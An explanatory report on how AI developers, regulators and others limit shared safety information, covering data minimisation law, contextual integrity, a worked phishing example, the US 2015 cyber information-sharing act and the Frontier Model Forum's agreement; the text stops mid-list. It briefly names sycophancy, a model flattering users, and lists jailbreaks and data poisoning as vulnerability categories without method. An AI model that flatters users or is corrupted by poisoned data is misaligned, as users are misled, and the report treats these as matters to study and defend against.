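# Limiting AI data sharing to safety-relevant information: privacy, competition and transparency

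## What information do AI governance systems pass around, and why limit it?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), the cloud companies that run AI models, outside evaluators and governments share information with one another about dangerous capabilities, attacks, accidents and misuse. Some of the agreements and laws that govern these exchanges limit them to what safety requires, so that a warning does not also disclose users' private conversations or companies' commercial secrets. In its broadest sense, such safety-relevant information is any information that could change a decision about preventing, detecting or responding to harm from an AI system. Each agreement or law uses its own narrower definition.

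Which information is relevant depends on who receives it. Suppose a chatbot gives a user workable advice on making a poison. An engineer at another company who wants to try the same request on another model needs its exact wording, but not the user's name, the user's other conversations or the price the customer pays. The police might need the user's name but have little use for the wording.

### Who holds what

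A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It holds the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves), the training data and the results of its own safety tests. A cloud host runs the model on its servers, so requests and answers pass through them. An application provider builds the product people use to reach the model and receives whatever they type into it. Users know things these companies can't see, especially what they did with the answers.

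One company can fill several of these roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives examples from that year's market. OpenAI was the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, so it had the whole record of ChatGPT's use. Duolingo Max, a language-learning product, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and both Duolingo and the host received usage data. The French company Mistral trained the model Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosted it on its own servers. Application providers and users often expect a host to keep their data private, but the host may still process usage data anonymously for safety monitoring or commercial reasons.

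Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run a copy. The usage data may then be spread across many small hosts, making it hard for any authority to collect.

Outside evaluators, government bodies and the public have less direct access to the data. An evaluator has its own test results and whatever access a developer chooses to grant. By 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes had voluntary agreements to test leading developers' models before release, while academics and other independent researchers often had only public sources. Governments have the reports that companies send them and their own surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's survey of how businesses use AI. The public has what companies choose to publish, news coverage, and the incident databases that civil society groups compile from those two sources. Members of the public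 may also have evidence without knowing it. For example, a job applicant whom an AI system has unfairly screened out may never learn that an AI system was involved.

### What people can learn after release

Developers test models before release, but the tests cannot fully predict what happens afterwards. Harm depends on who uses a model, for what, and with which other tools. Stein and colleagues therefore concentrate on information that arises once a model is in use, and they sort it into three kinds:

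- Model integration and usage information covers how a model reaches the market, which application providers build on it, and which industries take it up. Hosts usually have it.
- Application usage information covers what people do with a particular product. It comes from logs, user feedback and field tests, and application providers usually have it.
- Impact and incident information covers effects on society, harmful events and near misses, meaning events that caused no serious harm but could have. Observation from outside, through incident reports, surveys and economic statistics, usually captures it better than company records do.

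The paper also lists specific data points that governments could request, each with a benefit and a drawback. Anonymised chat logs, shared with users' consent, could help researchers study over-reliance on AI, failures of safeguards, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One drawback is the risk to privacy. Another is that asking for consent, though it protects users, skews the sample because they know they are sharing.

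Another proposal is to share misuse statistics, such as the number of requests a company has declined and accounts it has closed. These would show the scale of misuse and how well safeguards work. But a company that must report a high count has a reason to look less hard for misuse, and attackers can learn from the figures. A count of closed accounts identifies nobody, so a rule that protected only users' privacy would not address either problem.

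### Sharing, reporting and response

How much information these actors should pass to each other depends partly on how they pass it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one.

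| | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuing | Among all participants | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | Usually from a company to an authority | Awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case | Containment and repair |

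A single flaw can lead to all three. For example, a developer may find a way around its model's safeguards during its own tests. It may tell other developers so they can check their models before anyone exploits the flaw. This information sharing is usually voluntary. If an attacker later uses the flaw and causes harm that meets a legal definition, the developer may have to formally notify an authority. Meanwhile, its engineers and lawyers, perhaps with outside forensic consultants, work to contain the damage. They may need raw logs with more detail than would be useful to the other developers or the authority.

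The Forum argues that muddling these activities damages all of them. Sharing depends on trust, and companies will share less if they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage. If telling another developer about a weakness automatically required a company to report it to a regulator, the company would have a reason to keep quiet. The Forum would therefore keep formal reporting for events above a clear threshold and leave near misses and other early warnings mostly to voluntary sharing. Its members have an obvious interest in that arrangement, since they would carry the reporting duties. The worry that companies would keep quiet is still reasonable, but under this arrangement governments would learn of near misses only when a company chose to mention them.

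Outsiders can see little of what moves through these channels. In *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no public information on a framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. It also found it unclear how the Forum's members were using their sharing agreement.

### Why limit the flow?

The most familiar reason to limit sharing is users' privacy. People expect their use of an AI system to stay private, so they may type personal details into it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in its chapter of *General provisions*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In *What is personal data?*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission gives a health record as an example. The word "identifiable" means that data can be personal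 even without a name. For example, an unnamed chat log may mention a rare illness, an employer and a small town, which together can identify one person.

The definition has been under negotiation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed to keep the existing wording, but talks on the package were still to come. European law also has a principle of data minimisation, under which data should be adequate, relevant and limited to what its purpose requires.

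Commercial secrets need protection for two reasons. A company loses an advantage if a rival learns how it trained a model, and customers are harmed if rivals learn one another's plans, even when the companies share them willingly. Competition law deals with the harm to customers. It is concerned with competitively sensitive information, which lets rivals predict or align their conduct. For example, a developer that knew a rival planned to charge more for its next model could raise its own price with less fear of losing customers.

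According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the European Commission's guidelines make sensitivity in this sense depend, case by case, on how useful the information is to competitors, and treat exchanges of future prices and quantities as especially likely to lead to collusion. The Commission uses the term "commercially sensitive", while the British regulator uses "competitively sensitive". *Antitrust and information exchange*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the regulator itself acknowledges people often use the two interchangeably. In the United States, the Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would shield certain exchanges about AI security risks from competition law, but not exchanges of price or cost information.

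A safety warning can easily leave out price lists, but other commercial information is harder to separate because it can matter to both safety and competitors. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could ask for figures on AI use in each industry, which might reveal that a critical sector relies too heavily on AI or depends on too few suppliers. The same figures could show a competitor which industries nobody serves yet.

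*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an example. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, pointed out that less specific information can be hazardous too. An attacker has many possible methods to choose from, and a discussion of which ones most worry the defenders narrows the search, even if every fact in it is already public. The paper catalogues such risks but does not try to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they weigh against the benefits of openness.

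Removing irrelevant material from a report does little to reduce an information hazard. In a report about a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model round its safeguards), the dangerous part is the jailbreak itself, which other developers need to fix their own models. A governance system therefore has to limit who receives the report. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes plans to pass on safety tools and resources that are too sensitive to publish.

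The last reason is overload. A recipient with a thousand reports and no way to rank them may miss the one that matters. The Forum's May 2026 brief warns of "low-value noise", meaning information without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions. Broad definitions of a reportable incident could bury serious reports under trivial ones, and vague definitions could lead companies to report different things, making their reports impossible to compare. The brief gives no figures on how often this happens. Overload depends as much on the recipient as on the sender, since a regulator with more analysts can use more reports. The Forum recommends that institutions build their capacity to respond in step with the reports they expect.

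### What a limit can hide

The main argument against limiting what is shared is that some harms become visible only when someone combines pieces of information that seemed irrelevant separately. Stein and colleagues base their case for government monitoring on this. They want governments to link information about where models are used, what people do with them and what harm follows, and then to link the findings to specific remedies.

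In one of their examples, many employers screen job applications with products that rely on the same model. Each employer's records would show only one firm using one tool, which is unremarkable. Combined, the records would show that a bias in that model could shut the same applicants out of many jobs. But an employer that reported only recognised safety problems would not have shared its records.

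The paper's evidence comes mainly from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration links doctors' observations of individual patients to data on whole populations, which helps it decide when a drug needs a new warning label or should leave the market. Results elsewhere are more mixed. Stein and colleagues note that accident investigation boards sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. For AI, the benefits of linking data are still largely a prediction, though the reasoning is plausible.

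*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Schiff's office promoting the bill, describes a distillation attack, in which one company copies another's model by sending it huge numbers of prompts and collecting the answers. According to the summary, Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy legitimate customer could plausibly reach.

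All of those accounts were on one company's service, so the case is more directly relevant to combining records within a company than to sharing them between companies. According to the summary, OpenAI and Google have released similar reports. If a campaign spread its accounts evenly across three developers, each would see only a third of the pattern, and a rule that let them share only what they already recognised as an attack could prevent them from putting the whole pattern together.

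## What does data minimisation mean when the purpose is safety?

A limit on sharing can leave recipients with too little to act on, as when three developers each have evidence of only a third of an attack. European data protection law treats both too little data and too much as faults. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, on purpose limitation, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Article 5(1)(c), on data minimisation, requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.

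The purpose has to be defined first, because whether data is necessary depends on what it is for. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash et al., 2020) notes that a general aim such as "improving user experience" is usually too vague to count as a purpose. "Improving AI safety" is probably too vague as well. "Finding other accounts that are running this phishing campaign" is specific enough for someone to check whether each item in a record helps.

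### Adequate, relevant and necessary

The law does not define its three terms. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the British version of the GDPR, gives them plain meanings in its guidance:

- Adequate data is enough to fulfil the stated purpose properly.
- Relevant data has a rational link to that purpose.
- Data is limited to what is necessary if the organisation holds no more than the purpose needs.

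Data minimisation can require sharing more data, because the data must be adequate for its purpose. Biega and colleagues point out that leaving data out can make an analysis inaccurate, and that this often harms under-represented groups most. For example, a developer needs some conversations in Yoruba to find out whether its safeguards fail more often in that language.

The ICO tells organisations not to process personal data that is insufficient for its purpose. If a developer cuts so much from a misuse report that the recipient cannot use it, the report exposes someone's data for no benefit. The developer should either restore what is missing or leave the personal data out altogether. This adequacy requirement does not oblige a company to share anything, so any duty to report has to come from another law.

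According to the Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection*, an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. To learn how often a safeguard fails, a regulator usually needs only a count of failures from the developer, not chat logs.

The ICO also forbids organisations to collect personal data on the off-chance that it will be useful, but they may hold data for a foreseeable event that might never happen. Its guidance gives the example of an employer that records the blood groups of workers in hazardous jobs in case of an accident. Recording everyone else's would probably be excessive. By the same reasoning, a developer can more easily justify keeping logs of accounts its filters have flagged than logs of every user, though it may be hard to foresee which logs will matter.

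### Trade secrets are an analogy

All of these laws protect people. According to gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 14 Not Applicable to Legal Persons*, the GDPR does not cover data about companies as legal persons, including their names and contact details. A developer's training methods and price plans therefore fall outside it, unless they contain information about a person. Other laws protect commercial secrets and apply their own tests.

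It still makes sense to ask whether the recipient needs a trade secret to do its job. But the analogy with personal data is limited, because a company can speak for itself and choose to give up its own secrets, while the user whose conversation appears in a report is usually absent when two companies agree to exchange it. A company may also call something secret because it is embarrassing. The ICO, in its guidance on AI, warns organisations not to confuse commercial interests with data protection requirements. A developer cannot cite users' privacy as a reason not to explain why a safeguard failed if the explanation contains no personal data.

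### Five things a rule can limit

Deleting fields from a record, which limits its content, is the most obvious way to minimise it. A rule on sharing can limit five things in all:

- Content: which items travel. A developer might send the prompts and hold back the name of the person who wrote them.
- Precision: how much detail each item carries. The ICO's audit toolkit for AI suggests checking whether a postcode would produce the same result as a whole address.
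- Recipients: who may see the information. *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022) notes that minimisation applies to giving access to data as well as collecting it, and that a release to academic researchers typically needs less of it than a release to an insurer or the public.
- Permitted uses: what recipients may do with it. A rival could have permission to test its own filters with a set of prompts but not to train a model on them.
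- Retention: how long recipients may keep it. Deletion reduces the damage from a later leak, but the ICO also asks organisations to consider whether they will need to reproduce a result after the original data has gone.

A rule can be loose on one limit if it is strict on another. For example, a developer might send exact prompts to five named engineers who must delete them within a month, and publish only a summary. Some limits are easier to enforce than others. The sender applies limits on content and precision itself, before any data leaves its systems. Limits on use and retention depend on the recipient keeping a promise, and the sender may never find out if the recipient breaks it.

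### A formal version

The principle can also be written as an optimisation problem. Suppose a developer holds a record X and wants to send some version of it to one recipient. Let f be any way of editing the record, such as deleting fields, rounding numbers or reducing it to one sentence. The recipient sees f(X) and makes a decision.

Let L(f) be the harm to expect if the recipient makes the best decision it can from f(X), and L(full) the harm to expect if it has all of X. Let C(f) be the cost of the disclosure to privacy and commercial secrecy. The best disclosure is then the f that solves this problem:

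minimise C(f), subject to L(f) − L(full) ≤ ε

ε (epsilon) is the extra harm the rule allows in exchange for a smaller disclosure. The condition on the right corresponds to adequacy, since it excludes any version that leaves the recipient's decision more than ε worse. Minimising C(f) corresponds to necessity. Relevance follows because minimising C(f) removes any item that adds to C(f) but never affects the decision.

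Suppose a rival developer with the full record could stop 95 of every 100 copies of a phishing campaign. Without the attacker's email address it could stop 93, and without the prompts only 40. The email address can be left out if ε is three copies in every hundred, but must be included if ε is one. The formula doesn't determine the right value of ε, which should depend on the harm. Two more phishing emails are a nuisance, but a rule on biological weapons might allow almost no loss.

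These numbers hold only for the decision to block copies of the campaign. If the rival is deciding which of its own accounts to close, the email address may be the most useful item in the record. L(f) can be calculated only for a specified decision, so a record has no single smallest safe version for every decision. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists a similar open challenge for AI systems that act for a user, which is working out what data a task needs from a description in ordinary language.

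*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, calls methods "utility-first" if they fix the required level of usefulness and then minimise the loss of privacy. The survey describes them as a natural fit for consequential decisions because they guarantee the quality of the answer. The reverse approach limits the loss of privacy and then gets as much use from the data as that limit allows.

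The reverse approach is safer for the person in the record, because the utility-first formula requires sharing the complete record whenever nothing less is adequate, however private it is. The formula doesn't account for whether the decision is important enough to justify the disclosure, so someone has to judge that beforehand.

### What experiments found

Computer scientists have tested versions of this formula on film ratings, bank data and chatbot prompts, but not on safety reports. Biega and colleagues tied the purpose of collecting data to a measure of performance. They took about 2,500 users of a film-rating site, set aside 30% of them, and showed a recommendation system only a few of each person's ratings. They then measured how much worse its predictions became.

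Using 15 randomly chosen ratings per person left out 79% of the available data on average. The typical error of one standard algorithm rose from 0.818 to 0.828, on a scale running from 0.5 to 5. A second algorithm's error rose more, from 0.915 to 0.963. The paper warns against reading too much into such small differences, since most people give middling ratings. The system could work with few ratings from some people because it also learned from the full ratings of the other 70% of users.

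The paper compares two definitions of an acceptable loss. Global minimisation requires the average loss across users to stay below a threshold, ε, while per-user minimisation requires each person's loss to stay below it. The average loss stayed low, but some individuals' recommendations became much worse. Anyone writing a safety rule faces the same choice. Heavily edited reports might work well for a hundred routine scams and fail for the one serious attack, and that failure would barely change the average. It would be sensible to set ε separately for the most serious cases.

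Cutting the amount of data does not necessarily protect anyone. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) removed individual entries from datasets while capping the resulting drop in a model's performance. On records of 11,162 bank customers, their best method kept only 18.75% of the data for a 2% drop in accuracy. But on a set of handwritten digits, an attacker could still match almost every reduced image to its original after the researchers had removed about 80% of the data. The test favoured the attacker, who already had the full originals, but it still shows why C(f) has to measure the risk to people and not the number of fields. When the researchers changed their method to prioritise removing the most identifying features, they cut the re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy.

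There may also be no single minimum. Ganesh and colleagues ran one method five times on the bank data, and no two of the resulting datasets shared more than about a quarter of their entries. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, found a related problem in the permissions that AI agents need to use software. For about 30% of tasks built from Microsoft's published tables, several different sets of permissions were each sufficient, and none was a subset of another. The figure for comparable Google tasks was 3.2%.

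In one of Xu's examples, an agent needs to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two permissions would allow this: one covers 286 operations and lets the agent change data, while the other covers 565 operations but is read-only. Which permission is smaller depends on whether the owner worries more about snooping or damage. C(f) has the same problem because it combines privacy and commercial secrecy. Of two adequate versions of a report, one might reveal more about a user and the other more about the developer's safeguards. A company choosing between them has a reason to protect its own secrets first.

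How much a sender can remove also depends on how capable the recipient is. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, took 533 prompts containing personal details and looked for the most private version of each that still got a good enough answer. They could keep each detail, make it vaguer or delete it. They started with the most heavily edited version and restored details until the answer was good enough. On everyday prompts, GPT-5 still gave acceptable answers with 85.7% of the details deleted and another 8.6% made vaguer. With the smallest model they tested, they could delete only 19.3%.

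When the researchers asked models to pick the minimum without this search, the models mostly disclosed more than they needed to. Someone sending a safety report usually can't run such a search either. A developer, for example, can't test many versions of a warning on a regulator to find the least detailed one that the regulator can still use.

Even with a good method, there is no agreed way to judge the result. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *SoK* and found no standard way to measure usefulness or privacy, or to weigh one against the other. The law sets no numerical limit on privacy loss, such as the ε used in differential privacy. It requires data to be "limited to what is necessary", which they note is hard to apply when a little more accuracy requires a lot more data.

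### Contextual integrity

Data minimisation means limiting information to the least that a purpose requires. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a different approach, contextual integrity, which is based on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting it came from. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) quotes Nissenbaum as saying that people care not simply about restricting information but about "ensuring that it flows appropriately".

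According to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), the theory uses five parameters to describe the norms for any flow of information: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. A transmission principle is a condition on the transfer, such as confidentiality or consent. Changing one parameter can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) gives the example of someone who would happily share fitness tracker data with a doctor but not with an advertiser or an insurer.

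The two approaches often agree, but sharing information can satisfy either one and fail the other. Suppose people confide in a companion chatbot, and its developer wants to pass their conversations to outside researchers who study emotional dependence. The researchers may need the full conversations, so the transfer could pass a test of necessity. It could still violate the confidence in which people wrote, even if the purpose is good. Conversely, a patient who tells a doctor far more than turns out to be needed for the diagnosis has done nothing inappropriate.

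They also differ on whether withholding information can be wrong. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) stresses that society depends on rules that call for sharing some information as well as rules that restrict sharing. On that view, a developer that finds a flaw affecting its rivals' users might owe those rivals a warning. Minimisation would limit only what the warning could contain.

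Contextual integrity works best where people already share expectations, as they do about doctors. Few settled norms govern what one AI developer may tell another about a user. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* accepts that, without a norm, it may be impossible to say whether a flow of information is appropriate. *What's Privacy Good for?* reports another objection, that the theory is conservative and can excuse a harmful practice because it is established. For example, if developers have always kept their failures quiet, secrecy may look like the norm.

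The theory can also be used to judge the disclosure of someone's age, for example, but it is hard to apply when a recipient infers the age from other data, and chat logs are full of clues that allow this. Still, contextual integrity helps to decide whether a recipient should have a given kind of information at all, which the formula leaves out. Minimisation is more useful once it is established that the recipient should have it.

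### One phishing record, three recipients

In an invented example, an attacker spends nine days using a language model to write fake payroll notices and adapt them to the staff of particular companies. The attacker reaches the model through the product of a marketing firm, which is a customer of the model's developer. After the firm closes the attacker's account, it gives the developer the attacker's email address and a payment identifier (a code that stands for a bank card). The developer now has a record with seven fields.

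Three recipients could use some of the information about the incident. A rival developer must work out whether its own filters would miss the same trick and whether the attacker also has an account on its service. A regulator must decide whether the developer's safeguards were good enough and whether to demand changes. Members of the public must decide which emails to distrust and whether to rely on the product.

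| Field | Rival developer | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, without the targets' names | A sample, without the targets' names | A description of the fake notices |
| Account email | In coded form, for matching | No | No |
| Payment identifier | In coded form, for matching | No | No |
| Customer name | No | Yes, in confidence | No |
| Model version | No | Yes | Yes |
| Failed safeguard | How it failed | How it failed, and the repair | In general terms, after the repair |
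| Query volume | Approximate daily rate | Exact total and dates | Approximate total |

Whether an item goes in the table depends on how necessary it is as well as how sensitive it is. *Minim* (2026), a system that filters what an AI agent can see on a screen, scores each item separately for sensitivity and for necessity to the task. The account email would score high on sensitivity for every recipient, but only the rival has a use for it.

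The rival needs the exact wording of the prompts because a paraphrase might not get past its filters in the same way. The prompts also name the employees the attacker targeted. Those people may never have used the model, and replacing their names with placeholders should not affect the test. If the rival knows which safeguard failed, it knows where to look in its own system, and the daily rate shows what level of activity to search for.

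Both developers can look for the attacker's account by running their users' email addresses through the same one-way function and comparing the resulting codes. They can do the same with payment identifiers if they both record the same kind. Anyone who guesses an address can check the guess by coding it, so the coded addresses are not anonymous, though some cryptographic methods reveal less. The EU's standards for such coding may change. White reports that the member states' position on the Digital Omnibus includes an amendment on pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifying details with codes or similar substitutes.

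The rival does not need the customer's name, which would mainly help its sales team. The marketing firm is a company, so the GDPR does not protect its name, but customer lists are competitively sensitive. The rival also does not need the model version because it will be testing its own model. If the version were unreleased, naming it could reveal the developer's plans.

The regulator is checking the developer's own conduct, so it cannot rely entirely on the developer's summary. It needs enough of the original prompts to judge whether the developer described the failure accurately. The exact dates show how long the campaign ran before anyone stopped it, and the model version shows whether the developer's earlier safety tests covered the system that failed. The regulator also gets the marketing firm's name because it may want to ask how the firm screens its users.

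An office worker who receives a fake payroll notice needs to know what such notices look like, and businesses that use the model need to know which version was affected. Neither needs the prompts, and publishing them would let other criminals reuse them. If some of the marketing firm's other users are at risk, the firm can warn them directly without the developer naming the firm publicly.

The table would be different if the data were needed for a different decision. If the rival wanted only to repair its filters, it would not need the coded email and payment identifier. If the police were trying to find the attacker, they would want the original email and payment identifier and would have little use for the model version.

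The other limits can then protect whatever the developer sends. The rival could agree to show the record only to its security staff, to use it only against phishing, and to delete the coded identifiers after 30 days if it finds no match. It could keep the prompts longer, since it will want to rerun them each time it changes its filters.

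## How do companies limit the safety information they give each other?

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share certain information about cyberattacks, such as the phishing campaign in the example above. In March 2025, six AI companies agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about risks specific to the most capable models. Both schemes are voluntary and limit what companies may share. The Act focuses more on removing personal data, while the Forum's agreement focuses more on what recipients do with the information.

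### What the 2015 Act covers

The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice explain the Act to companies in DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), which does not have the force of law. The Act covers defensive measures, such as a firewall rule that blocks an attack, and cyber threat indicators. An indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of these:

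- an attacker's attempts to scout a system
- a security vulnerability, or a method of exploiting one or defeating a security control
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- an attacker's remote control of compromised machines
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of what the attacker stole
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure

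The word "necessary" probably excludes the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive, though a company could extract the indicators and share those. An engineering firm could warn similar firms by describing the types of files that intruders took, without sending the files. Background information can count as necessary if the recipient needs it to understand the threat. For example, a company reporting suspicious logins could include examples of the same user's normal behaviour.

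The Act also lets companies share information only for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting computer systems or the information on them. DHS and DOJ give the example of a software supplier that attackers have compromised. A researcher who names the supplier to its customers so that they can check their own systems has a cybersecurity purpose, but a competitor who spreads the name to sell its own product does not.

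DHS's Automated Indicator Sharing system passes cyber threat indicators between computers in real time. It accepts only a standard set of fields, so a sender can't attach a customer file by mistake. But its records usually lack the detail a regulator needs in an incident report.

### What companies must remove

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* requires a company to remove some personal information from a cyber threat indicator before sharing it. The company must remove information "not directly related to a cybersecurity threat" that it "knows at the time of sharing" to be personal information about a specific individual or to identify one. It may therefore keep personal information that is directly related to the threat, as well as unrelated information that it does not know to be personal.

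The knowledge condition makes the duty narrower than many privacy rules. DHS and DOJ contrast it with rules that cover any information "linked or linkable" to a person. If a server log contains the username bluefin77 and the company doesn't know whose it is, the company may leave the username in, even if a recipient could identify the user. Under the GDPR, which covers anyone who is identifiable, the username would probably count as personal data.

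A company must either review each indicator or use a technical tool set up to remove such information. Each onward transfer also counts as a new act of sharing, so a recipient that recognises bluefin77 as one of its own customers may have to remove the name before passing the record on.

Personal information is directly related to a threat if someone needs it to detect, prevent or mitigate that threat. In a phishing email, the sender's address, subject line, text and any malicious link usually meet this test, but the recipients' names usually do not. A developer sharing the phishing record from the earlier example could therefore include the attacker's email address but would normally remove the targeted employees' names.

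Companies sometimes need to share information that identifies a person. If an attacker takes over one employee's account at a large corporation and uses it to send phishing emails, other companies need that employee's exact address, because blocking every email from the corporation would stop too many genuine ones. If the attackers are targeting particular managers, a general description such as "senior management" is often enough. A job title can identify someone, as "CEO" plus a company name does, but a company may still share it if others need it to protect themselves.

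The government thought the rule might confuse people. A review by DHS and DOJ (2020) reworded the privacy guidelines to make clear that federal agencies need not remove all known personal information, but must first check whether it is directly related to a threat. In 2025, Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late?* quoted a law firm's view that identifying and removing personal information is among the Act's most challenging obligations.

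Limiting what is shared is likely to be even harder with chatbot records, because they include prompts that users write. DHS and DOJ list types of information that are unlikely to be directly related to a threat, including medical, financial, educational and personnel records. They advise particular care with messages written by users, since these are more likely to contain such details.

The Act does not punish a company that fails to remove what it should, but the company loses the Act's protections for that exchange, and any other law that the exchange breaks then applies. The protections block lawsuits, override conflicting privacy laws and exempt the information from public-records requests. They also shield the exchange from competition law, within limits that matter for competing AI developers.

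### What inspectors found

Official reviews have found few problems with how federal agencies handle personal data under the Act. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Agencies Met Legislative Requirements for Protecting Privacy When Sharing Threat Information* (2018) that the government's written policies met all eight of the Act's provisions on removing personal information. A joint review by seven inspectors general the next year was less favourable to the Defense Department, which Nextgov's *Government Makes Strides Sharing Cyber Threat Information* (2020) described as the government's only laggard in complying with the Act.

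GAO's *Implementation of the 2015 Information Sharing Act* (2025) reported that all seven agencies had met the requirements by July 2025. Its finding that the agencies removed personal information before sharing relied on a 2023 report from the inspectors general.

The inspectors' most recent joint report is IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which the intelligence agencies' inspector general compiled. For 2023 and 2024, it found no cases of agencies improperly sharing personal information and no adverse effects on privacy.

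The evidence for these findings is limited. On personal data, the report mostly relays statements by agency officials, and the inspectors tested examples only "as needed". The Act also requires the inspectors to assess whether companies sent the government personal information that they should have removed, but the report cites officials' statements that their own agencies had not shared any. It doesn't examine what companies sent each other, which is most relevant to AI developers.

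The volume of data makes thorough checking difficult. According to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the automated system carried about 1 million indicators and defensive measures in 2023 and more than 10 million in 2024. The DHS inspector general selected 34 of them for its review, using judgement instead of random sampling. Even a random sample of 34 would have about a 70% chance of missing an error that affected 1% of items, which in 2024 would be more than 100,000 items.

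Civil liberties groups also worry that the government could use the information for purposes other than cybersecurity. IC OIG reports that the Justice Department does not track how often shared information contributes to a prosecution. Senior prosecutors generally could not recall any case that had used it as evidence, which offers some reassurance but relies on their memories.

### A law that keeps expiring

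Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Short extensions have since revived it, first until 30 January 2026 and then until 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). The current extension runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). According to the blog Bureaucracy Times, the Act has lapsed twice (*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

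Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal of the Act, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, so the delay has little to do with the Act's privacy rules. Industry groups want Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill, according to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026).

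Information that companies obtained under the Act before it expired stays protected, but anything they share during a lapse does not have the same protection. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies may become less willing to share without it. So far there is little sign that sharing has collapsed. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change", though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. This is one person's impression, and the Act was in force for most of the period, so it doesn't show what would happen if the protections ended permanently.

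The larger problem for AI developers may be that the Act's definitions do not specifically mention AI. Daniel thinks the definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but that Congress should add terms such as "distillation attacks", the kind of model copying that Anthropic caught.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's agreement names AI risks. Its signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Before they signed it, the Forum shared information less formally. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum made sure the right researchers at the other companies knew about them.

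According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what the agreement would cover. They settled on three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from.
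- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. Companies can share information about possible attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. They include helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses:

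- Threat detection: improving detection systems and gathering intelligence on attackers, including profiles of them.
- Safe model development: for example, training a model on artificial data to close a known safety gap.
- Incident response: preparing plans for particular threats.
- Model evaluations: building tests, including exercises in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.
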